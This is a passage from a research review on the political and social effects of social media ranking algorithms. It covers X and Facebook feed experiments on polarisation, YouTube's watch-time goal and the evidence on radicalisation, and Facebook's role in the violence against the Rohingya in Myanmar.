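The Meta experiments took the ranking away from people who were already using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested giving it to people who weren't. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they normally used. The ranked For You feed was the default, and 76% used it. The other 24% had chosen the newest-first Following feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

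People who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations relative to those who stayed on newest-first. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching from the ranked feed to newest-first had no detectable effect on any of these views. This half of the experiment had 3,759 participants, compared with 1,206 in the half that found an effect, so a small sample does not explain the null result.

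Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. X's ranking showed more posts by political activists than the newest-first feed did, and far fewer by news organisations (11% of posts, compared with 27%). People who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the newest-first feed, so turning the ranking off does not remove them. By the end of the study, people who had moved to the ranked feed had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their newest-first feeds than people who had not moved.

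Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use the term hysteresis for cases where removing a cause does not undo its effect. They give the example of people who have spent years learning a language with Duolingo. If they stop for a week, they will still speak it almost as well, but this does not show that the app taught them nothing. Similarly, a person's politics may stay much the same three months after a platform replaces a ranking they have used for a decade.

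The X result calls for caution. People who had deliberately switched to the newest-first feed differ from people who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they accept that an unrecorded difference, such as a stronger wish for control, could explain part of it. The shift to the right may also be peculiar to X in 2023. It could reflect what drew most engagement there or choices by the company, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

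The study also found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction, which limits how far hysteresis can explain the Meta results. Earlier use of the ranking might have shaped Facebook users' opinions in ways that a newest-first feed could not reverse. But if ranked feeds quickly made people dislike their opponents, the study should have found that effect among the X users who moved to one, and it found none over seven weeks.

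### Moving hostile posts up and down

Reranking only the hostile posts has had a clearer effect on feelings than replacing the whole ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered X's For You feed as people read it, without needing X's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of all posts in participants' feeds.

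The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension did not change their feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved flagged posts far down the feed for a random half. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts for a random half. Afterwards, people shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and people shown more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

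Both results are only just statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. Their similar size is also a little odd, since the first group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its comparison group and the second saw only 23% more. The intervals are too wide to show whether adding a hostile post has a larger effect than removing one. Still, the two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and most participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

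Short surveys inside the feed also recorded changes in anger and sadness of about four to five points out of 100, but these had faded by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the warmer or colder feelings towards the other party lasted.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect feelings, but it does not show that ranking by engagement is why people see them. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement would move them up the feed. However, flagged posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. This seems to conflict with the Twitter study, where the ranking favoured angry or hostile political tweets, although the two studies defined hostility differently and took place 17 months apart.

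Platforms also change too much for one result to be conclusive. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn in a commentary accompanying the *Science* article that a finding about Twitter from four years ago may not apply to X today.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray and colleagues extended the browser method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five new rankings, three from a competition they held and two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension applied one of the five to each treated participant's desktop feeds, while a comparison group kept the platforms' own rankings. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

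| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | Lower by 0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that linked liberals to typically conservative views, or the reverse | Lower, not significant |
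| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, up to 15% of the feed | Lower by 0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate their result with reversing two and a half years of polarisation. The conversion is fair, but the effect is very small by the usual standards for effect sizes.

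The team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed significantly: polarisation, time on the platforms and people's reports of their experiences there. Wellbeing, empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change. Even Add News did not improve knowledge of the news. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the overall effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Both facts make it less likely that the weak polarisation result is luck, which is a risk when researchers test ten outcomes.

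As participants dropped out, survey responses fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 3,739 just before the presidential inauguration in January. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which would have biased the comparison.

The effect was no larger after several months than the one Piccardi and colleagues measured after a week. The experiments changed different things, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that small effects on each user build up steadily over time. Stray and colleagues argue that their result is too low because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Everyone writing posts, including journalists and politicians, was also still writing for the platforms' normal rankings.

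### Why an experiment on individuals can miss most of an effect

The last of these reasons is an example of interference between users. Suppose that a platform with tens of millions of users replaces its newest-first feed with an engagement ranking, and that dislike of the other party then rises from 40 to 45 degrees. Half a degree of this comes from each person's own feed picking out angrier posts. The other 4.5 degrees come from a change in what people write. Writers notice that anger gets attention and produce more of it, so every feed contains more anger, whatever order the posts are in. For any one user:

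dislike = 40 + 0.5 × D + 4.5 × S

D is 1 if the user has the engagement feed and 0 if they have the newest-first feed. S is the share of all users who have the engagement feed.

Some years later, researchers switch 10,000 randomly chosen people back to a newest-first feed and compare them with 10,000 who keep the engagement ranking. S stays very close to 1 for both groups because 10,000 people are a tiny part of the platform.

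| Situation | D | S | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the platform adopted engagement ranking | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| In the experiment, newest-first group | 0 | 1 | 44.5 |
| In the experiment, engagement group | 1 | 1 | 45.0 |

The experiment compares the last two rows, which differ by 0.5 degrees, while the ranking's total effect is 5 degrees. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, chance alone will typically make the two group averages differ by about 0.35 degrees, and the test will miss the true 0.5-degree difference about seven times in ten. The researchers would then correctly report that changing one person's feed had no detectable effect, but a reader would be badly wrong to conclude that the ranking had not polarised the country.

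There is good evidence that indirect effects can be this important. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message let American Facebook users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who received the message and another 280,000 through their Facebook friends, so the total was more than five times the direct effect. The experimenters could count the indirect votes because they knew who was friends with whom.

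The 4.5 degrees in the worked example are invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for polarisation. Interference can also make the total effect smaller than the direct one, for example if angrier feeds drove some people to stop posting about politics or to mute the worst offenders. Because interference could be used to explain away any null result, that explanation needs independent evidence that people change what they write.

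Evidence on whether engagement ranking changes what people post is mixed. After Facebook's 2018 ranking change, European political parties and BuzzFeed's chief executive described pressure to post differently. But ordinary Bluesky users did not post or share differently during eight weeks with an engagement feed. The effect may come mainly from professionals, who track how each post performs and have money or votes at stake. If so, it would take longer than eight weeks to appear, and an experiment on readers would not detect it at all.

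Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting connected groups of users, so that friends receive the same treatment, and combining experiments with observational data and simulations. A platform could also introduce a new ranking in some countries months before others. This would show whether national newspapers and parties change what they publish, which a test on even a large group of connected friends would not. But each country would count as only one observation, so in a test with 20 countries, an election or a war in two or three of them could easily hide an effect of a few degrees.

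### A ranking that learned from a health campaign

Ranking systems learn from how users behave, so an intervention that changes behaviour can also change the ranking. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to spend less time on it late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users and left a comparison group's feeds unchanged.

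In the week of the campaign, the users who received the reminders increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the system's data. The system had rarely shown some people videos about celebrities, so it had little data on whether they would enjoy them, and everyday use was unlikely to fill the gap. The campaign showed these people celebrity videos, and many of them responded. The system used the new data and kept recommending related videos after the reminders ended. This persistence is the best evidence for the explanation, because novelty alone would not account for it.

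The platform did not intend or expect this result, and a short test might have hidden the reason for it. The campaign would have looked like a success if staff had judged it by how many people watched the reminders.

The same kind of learning could affect the browser experiments. When an extension hides hostile posts, X still records what the person reads and likes, and may start to supply different posts in response. This might strengthen the treatment over time or counteract it. If the ranking predicts each person's behaviour from that of similar users, data from the treated group could also change what the comparison group sees, which would be another form of interference.

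### What other rankings cost a platform

The obvious cost of an alternative to engagement ranking is lost use, which the experiments measured in different ways.

| Alternative | Platform and year | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Substantially less time and activity |
| Newest first | X, 2023 | 0.06 SD less engagement, not significant |
| Hostile posts moved down | X, 2024 | No significant change in time, reposts or likes |
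| Five alternative rankings combined | Facebook, 2024–25 | 0.37 minutes a day less |
| Five alternative rankings combined | Reddit, 2024–25 | 0.2 minutes a day less |
| Five alternative rankings combined | X, 2024–25 | 0.32 minutes a day more |

A newest-first feed reduced use of Facebook and Instagram more than any other option, with no measurable benefit for polarisation. Moving hostile posts down on X had a much smaller effect on use, though accounts differ on its size. The 2024 version of the study by Piccardi and colleagues reports no significant change in use. A later ScienceBlog article reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they did see.

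The rise in time on X is the most surprising figure in the table. If X's ranking already held people's attention as well as any ranking could, replacing it should only have reduced the time they spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing business. This goes slightly beyond the data, because the extension measured time only on desktop computers and could not detect changes in phone use. One of the five rankings, Diverse Approval, also significantly reduced time on X, while the other four appeared to increase it.

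People with the alternative rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks, by 0.038 SD. The largest declines were for Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD). Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and news is often unpleasant to read. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarisation by almost as much as Add News did, without a significant decline in reported experience.

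The Bluesky study suggests that this drawback is avoidable. Its third ranking moved down posts from people who post extremely often, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. After the election, people with this feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

Platforms can also rank by what people say they want, predicting survey answers much as they predict likes, although they have far fewer answers to learn from. This carries a political risk. In the Twitter study, re-sorting each person's tweets by stated preference reduced hostility, but almost entirely because people saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed much of this problem, although there were only about 20 tweets per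 person to choose from.

Another signal is approval from people who usually disagree. Stray told Hendrix that a news story both Republicans and Democrats rate highly is probably better than a story only one party likes. Twitter's Community Notes system already uses this principle to choose which corrections to display. With this signal, the company doesn't have to decide which side is right, but an accurate report may rank low because one party finds it embarrassing.

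Letting users choose their own ranking costs a platform little, but it doesn't change much because most controls are used by only 1% or 2% of people. The default ranking therefore determines what nearly everyone sees. Companies have changed that default for some subjects. Besides Facebook, two platforms that Stray could not name said they had reduced the role of engagement in ranking political posts.

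Larger changes are hard to make because measures such as Facebook's quality filters reduce use at first and bring benefits only later. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit two years away, when nobody can be sure what will be good by then.

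## YouTube's watch-time goal and the question of radicalisation

In 2012, YouTube made viewing time its main measure of success. Critics later blamed that decision for leading viewers to extremist and conspiracy videos. Testing this claim requires following individual viewers through long runs of recommendations, which is harder than comparing two versions of a feed.

### From clicks to hours watched

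When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the system was designed mainly to increase views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives Goodrow's example of what went wrong. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a clip with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If they then tried several more clips, the system counted every click as a success, even when the video disappointed them.

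In March 2012 YouTube began favouring videos that people kept watching. Its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to recommending television shows by how many people flipped past them. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%, but just as many people visited the site and watch time rose. One creator, whose videos Goodrow considered misleading, rang to complain that he had quit his job to make them and would now have to go back to work.

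The change also suited the business, since people who watch for longer see more advertisements. YouTube explained later that year that it now chose suggestions to increase viewing time over several videos, not only the next one. More viewing, it wrote, "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". YouTube was treating watch time as a proxy for happiness. In autumn 2012, The Information reports, its leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level then. They told staff that the target mattered more than revenue and would guide every major decision. YouTube reached it in 2016, and Goodrow wrote in *You know what's cool?* that the billion hours represented people's enjoyment.

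Making watch time the goal fixed the problem with misleading thumbnails, but people can spend a long time watching a video for bad reasons as well as good ones. The table uses invented figures to compare three videos.

| Video | Clicks per 100 showings | Minutes watched per click | Minutes per 100 showings | Viewers' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading fight clip | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 |
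| News report | 5 | 4 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Long conspiracy film | 2 | 40 | 80 | 4.8 |

A recommendation system might have to rank three videos, including a fight clip and a conspiracy film. The fight clip comes first if the system counts clicks, but the conspiracy film comes first if it counts minutes watched, because the people who open the film watch for much longer, even though fewer people want to open it than either of the other videos. Asking viewers for ratings doesn't help, because only people who chose to watch the film rate it.

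YouTube had this last problem after 2016, when it began using surveys, likes, dislikes and shares to "focus on satisfaction". Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, quote the Stanford researcher Becca Lewis on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 likes for every dislike. By 2019 YouTube had added an internal metric called "quality watch time", but had not decided how to define quality. YouTube still takes time spent into account, though a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land says its weight varies between people and may be greater on a television than on a phone.

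### The radicalisation claim

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises her examples, in which videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants and videos about jogging led to ultramarathons. This is popularly called a rabbit hole, a run of ever more similar or more extreme recommendations from a system that reacts to what the user has just watched. The idea was plausible because YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time.

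The watch-time goal could radicalise people only if the system learned that more extreme videos hold attention for longer, recommended them to people who would not otherwise have watched them, and shifted those people's beliefs as a result.

There is little evidence on how well extreme videos hold attention, because YouTube does not publish watch time by type of video. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found that by 2018 white supremacist channels drew nearly one comment for every five views, more than any other group they studied. But a few devoted fans can leave many comments, so a high comment rate does not show that the average viewer watches longer.

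Liu and colleagues measured viewing time directly, on a replica of YouTube whose suggestions they controlled. In one experiment, politically moderate people who started on a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when most suggestions were also liberal. In another, moderates who started on a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner when most suggestions were also conservative. Both effects are large relative to the average session of 23 minutes. The videos were one-sided rather than extreme, but the results suggest that a system optimised for watch time would learn to recommend one-sided videos to some viewers and not to others.

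Extreme videos probably contributed little to YouTube's goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, reports that harmful misinformation and videos close to breaking its rules made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, less than meditation videos. The share may have been higher a year earlier, before YouTube began recommending such videos less. Even with a tiny overall share, these videos could make up a large part of a few people's viewing.

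### The 2019 change and the evidence from before it

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline" content, or that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. Fortune (2019) linked the announcement to a BuzzFeed investigation, which had found that YouTube still suggested conspiracy videos and hate groups after ordinary news searches.

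The change covered less than 1% of videos. These stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to the channels' subscribers. To identify them, YouTube asked outside evaluators to judge a sample of videos, with up to nine opinions on each, and trained models to apply those judgements to the rest. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported in June that views of this material from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the United States. By the autumn, after more than 30 changes, the company said that watch time of the material from recommendations to non-subscribers had fallen by 70%. It had extended the measures well beyond the United States by March 2021.

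If YouTube's figure of a 70% fall is right, its recommendation system was generating more than three times as much of this viewing at the start of 2019 as it was that autumn. The figure is one of the few indications of how the old system behaved, and it suggests that recommendations had been bringing borderline videos many viewers who did not subscribe to the channels. But YouTube compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of users, so changes in the news or in what people uploaded could explain some of the fall. The figure also excludes viewing that came from search or links.

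The best independent evidence of people moving towards extreme channels before 2019 comes from YouTube comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected 72 million comments from 349 channels, including channels from three political groups. Alt-right channels promoted white supremacist ideas, such as a whites-only state. Alt-lite channels denied being white supremacist but entertained related conspiracy theories. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose set of academics and podcasters who discussed controversial subjects such as race and IQ.

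The team identified people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups. Of those it could still track in 2018, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video, mostly only once or twice. Among people who had previously commented only on large media channels' videos, about 5% did. About 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups' videos. Nearly all the comments were friendly. In a random sample of 900, the team found five that criticised the video.

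These figures are good evidence that people moved towards extreme channels, but they don't show why. The hosts appeared on each other's programmes, so a viewer could follow them from one to the next without the algorithm. Joe Rogan, for example, interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Alt-right channels were also growing quickly, which gave people more chances to comment on them.

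Browsing records from 2016 to 2019 suggest that viewers' own interests mattered more than YouTube's recommendations. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of these records by Hosseinmardi and others, in which 36% to 41% of visits to far-right and similar videos came from outside YouTube. On average, people did not watch more radical videos as a session went on, as they would if rabbit holes were common. The records are valuable because most of them predate the 2019 change to YouTube's recommendations, but they show only what people watched, not what YouTube recommended.

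### Audits of the later system

Researchers can't rerun the old recommendations, so nearly every audit tests the system after January 2019. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gathered more than 2 million video recommendations while logged out between May and July of that year, and simulated users who clicked at random. A simulated user who started on an Alt-lite channel and followed five suggested channels came across an Alt-right channel about one time in 25. When users followed suggested videos instead, it happened about one time in 2,000. Even that figure is too high, because the simulation left out the unrelated videos that made up most of the suggestions.

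Audits that used personalised accounts have produced mixed results. Liu and colleagues report that Haroon and others ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. The videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations. Brown and others had real people log in and click through more than 20 recommendations by a fixed rule, and found a modest link between a person's politics and the slant of the recommendations. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), Ledwich and Zaitsev's 2019 audit found that the recommendation system favoured mainstream media over fringe channels.

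Newer audits cover narrower subjects. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) examines whether tracking on other websites affects what YouTube recommends. Like the earlier audits, they cannot show what the recommendation system did before 2019.

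From July to December 2020, Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to log the videos that 1,181 Americans watched and the suggestions beside each video. The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which they considered milder but still potentially harmful.

The researchers counted a rabbit-hole event when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel while not subscribed to any channel of that type. These events were much rarer as a share of visits than as a share of people. They made up 0.01% of video visits, but 3% of participants had at least one, and 1% had one that ended on an extremist channel. If that 1% held for YouTube's roughly 250 million American users, about 2.5 million people would have reached an extremist channel this way in under six months.

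About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is too few to show much about how such viewers typically behave. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of those channels. Heavier viewers of both types of channel also tended to have scored higher on hostile sexism and racial resentment in a survey from late 2018.

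Resentful people may have sought out these videos themselves, but by late 2018 they could already have spent years with the old recommendations, which might have contributed to their resentment or led them to subscribe. In the experiment on X, people who moved to the ranked feed similarly began following more conservative activists. If a single recommendation leads someone to subscribe to a channel, their later visits will look like their own choice.

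### Separating what viewers seek from what the system supplies

Viewing records reflect both what people want and what YouTube offers them. Audits with automated accounts show where the recommendations lead, but not what a real viewer would have chosen instead. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used bots that imitated real users to try to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of users' own preferences.

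The researchers started from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 people's viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos and 32 centrist. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would see four users with the same tastes. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person's choices and followed a simple rule: take the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

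preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Under all three rules, the person watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have provided. The baseline gap was between 0.016 and 0.047, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08, and it grew by 0.002 or 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60. The bots differed little for centrist users.

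A second experiment tested how quickly recommendations adjust when a user's tastes change. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a moderate user watches. Far-right suggestions nearly vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

This is strong evidence that in early 2023 YouTube was not steadily pulling passive viewers towards the far right. It is much weaker evidence that recommendations had no part in what far-right viewers watched, because a real person's viewing history includes recommendations they accepted. Suppose three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right and a viewer always picks one of them. A bot choosing at random would pick one only 10% of the time, and under the formula, the whole difference would count as the viewer's preference. Yet without the sidebar, the viewer might never have found those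 videos. To measure the full effect of recommendations, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without them.

The bots also choose only from existing videos, but creators may adapt to what the system rewards, as publishers did on Facebook. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe one Alt-right channel, The Golden One, that began with videos about exercise and gaming and turned increasingly to politics. They don't show that the watch-time goal caused this change. If the goal did encourage creators to make more extreme videos, an audit of recommendations would miss that effect, much as feed experiments can miss changes in what politicians post.

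### Whether recommendations change opinions

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people to test whether slanted recommendations change political opinions. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and about a week later watched up to five real videos on a replica of the YouTube site. After each video, they chose the next from four suggestions. Half the participants saw two suggestions from each side of the issue, while the rest saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not.

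People given the slanted suggestions watched more one-sided videos, but in most comparisons their opinions did not measurably change. The two exceptions were both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

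The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes directly by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalating sequences had no detectable effect beyond that of the constant ones. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, which shows that the method could detect persuasion.

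Together, the experiments are good evidence that half an hour of slanted recommendations does not radicalise the average viewer. They could still miss a large effect on a few people. If 1% of viewers moved halfway along the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.005, but the first three experiments could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.02 to 0.04. The sessions were also too short to show what happens over months or years. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are much closer to what critics of YouTube fear than the minimum wage is.

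## Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, according to The Irish Times' *Myanmar committed acts of genocide against Rohingya minority, top UN court rules* (2026). Facebook was by then the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, and posts urging violence against the Rohingya had spread on it for years. The company did not want this harm, but some of its users did, including the army. Any assessment of Facebook's design therefore has to separate the product's contribution from those users' actions.

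### A new internet and an old persecution

Around 2010, only about 1% of people in Myanmar had a phone, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. Foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014 and SIM cards became cheap. Facebook had arrived in 2011, and survivors allege that it arranged with telecommunications companies to preload its app on new phones. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) gives an estimate of 20 million Facebook users in a population of 50 million.

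The persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook was widely used in Myanmar. The army drove more than 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. The state also denied most of them citizenship and restricted their marriages and births. In 2012, when few people in Myanmar had phones, violence in Rakhine State forced about 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya.

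In July 2014, a false story that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook, and two people died in the violence that followed in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city. The riot ended after the government imposed a curfew and blocked Facebook there. In May 2015, David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Journalists and local groups gave the company similar warnings.

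On 25 August 2017, Rohingya militants attacked police posts, and the army responded with what it called clearance operations. The International Court of Justice found that security forces had killed thousands of Rohingya civilians, according to AFP's *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026). The court ruled in November 2026 that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, the first time it had condemned a state for the crime of genocide itself, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026).

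### Propaganda by the army

The New York Times reported in October 2018, in an investigation summarised by Transcend, that Myanmar's army had spent years spreading hate propaganda and false news on Facebook. Soldiers set up pages that seemed to be about pop stars and other harmless subjects, built large followings, and then used the pages to spread the army's material. In August 2018, a year after the army's campaign against the Rohingya began, Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts linked to the army. Almost 12 million people had followed them.

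The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes eight paragraphs to the army's "Facebook military network". Staschen (2026) quotes the judges' finding that the army "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through it. The judges also considered anti-Rohingya hate speech among the facts that might show genocidal intent. The case was against a state, so they did not have to decide whether Facebook's design had helped.

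Ranking posts by engagement helps propagandists because even objections to a post help it spread. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how this defeated a campaign against hate speech. In 2014 Facebook gave local activists digital stickers with messages such as "think before you share", which people could post under hateful content. The activists noticed that the ranking treated the stickers as a sign of interest and showed the hateful posts to more people.

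The army could also do harm without the ranking. In September 2017 it used Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, to spread rumours among Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and among Muslims that Buddhists were. Such messages go directly to the people the sender or a forwarder chooses, so a feed that showed the newest posts first would not have affected their spread.

Organised campaigns against the Rohingya have since spread to the countries where they took refuge. In October 2026 attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two clips that seemed to show Rohingya youths insulting Malays went viral on Facebook. Police believe the clips prompted the attack. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) links the attack to a months-long campaign of AI-generated videos that bots and fake accounts helped spread.

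### Weak moderation

In 2018 Reuters found more than 1,000 Facebook posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, almost all in Burmese. Some called them dogs or maggots and others urged readers to shoot them, according to Firstpost's *Rohingyas sue Facebook for $150 billion over Myanmar violence*. Facebook's rules already banned much of this material. The collection shows that Facebook left up posts that broke its rules, but not how common such posts were.

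Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of Facebook's content reviewers spoke Burmese. Survivors allege that people could write posts in Burmese but had to use an English form to report them.

In November 2018, Facebook acknowledged in Warofka's *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018) that before that year "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence. The admission covers moderation but not ranking. It is consistent with the company's longstanding account, described in PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), that malicious people had misused a neutral platform.

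By 2015 Facebook staff had heard that the site could help to cause mass violence, and the company knew how few Burmese speakers it employed. The harm is therefore hard to call unforeseen, even if nobody there expected a genocide. Hiring more Burmese speakers would have cost little compared with the company's income. This is the strongest part of the case against Facebook, and it does not depend on any claim about how Facebook ranked posts.

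### The case against the ranking

The survivors set out the argument about ranking most fully in their lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit judges in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) illustrate it with a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. In this example, the false story draws more reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the attention encourages the user to write similar stories.

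The lawsuit concerns the engagement ranking that Facebook adopted in 2009, not the points it introduced in January 2018, which came too late to have contributed to the attacks of 2017. The earlier system already took account of likes and comments. If engagement rises as posts get closer to breaking Facebook's rules, as Zuckerberg later wrote, that system would have favoured inflammatory posts in Myanmar too. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has published measurements of how much further it made hateful posts spread in Myanmar.

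### What the inquiries concluded

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar carried out the first major inquiry. Its investigators interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and studied satellite images, documents and videos. This was strong evidence about the army's crimes, the main subject of the inquiry, but it could not show how Facebook chose which posts to display.

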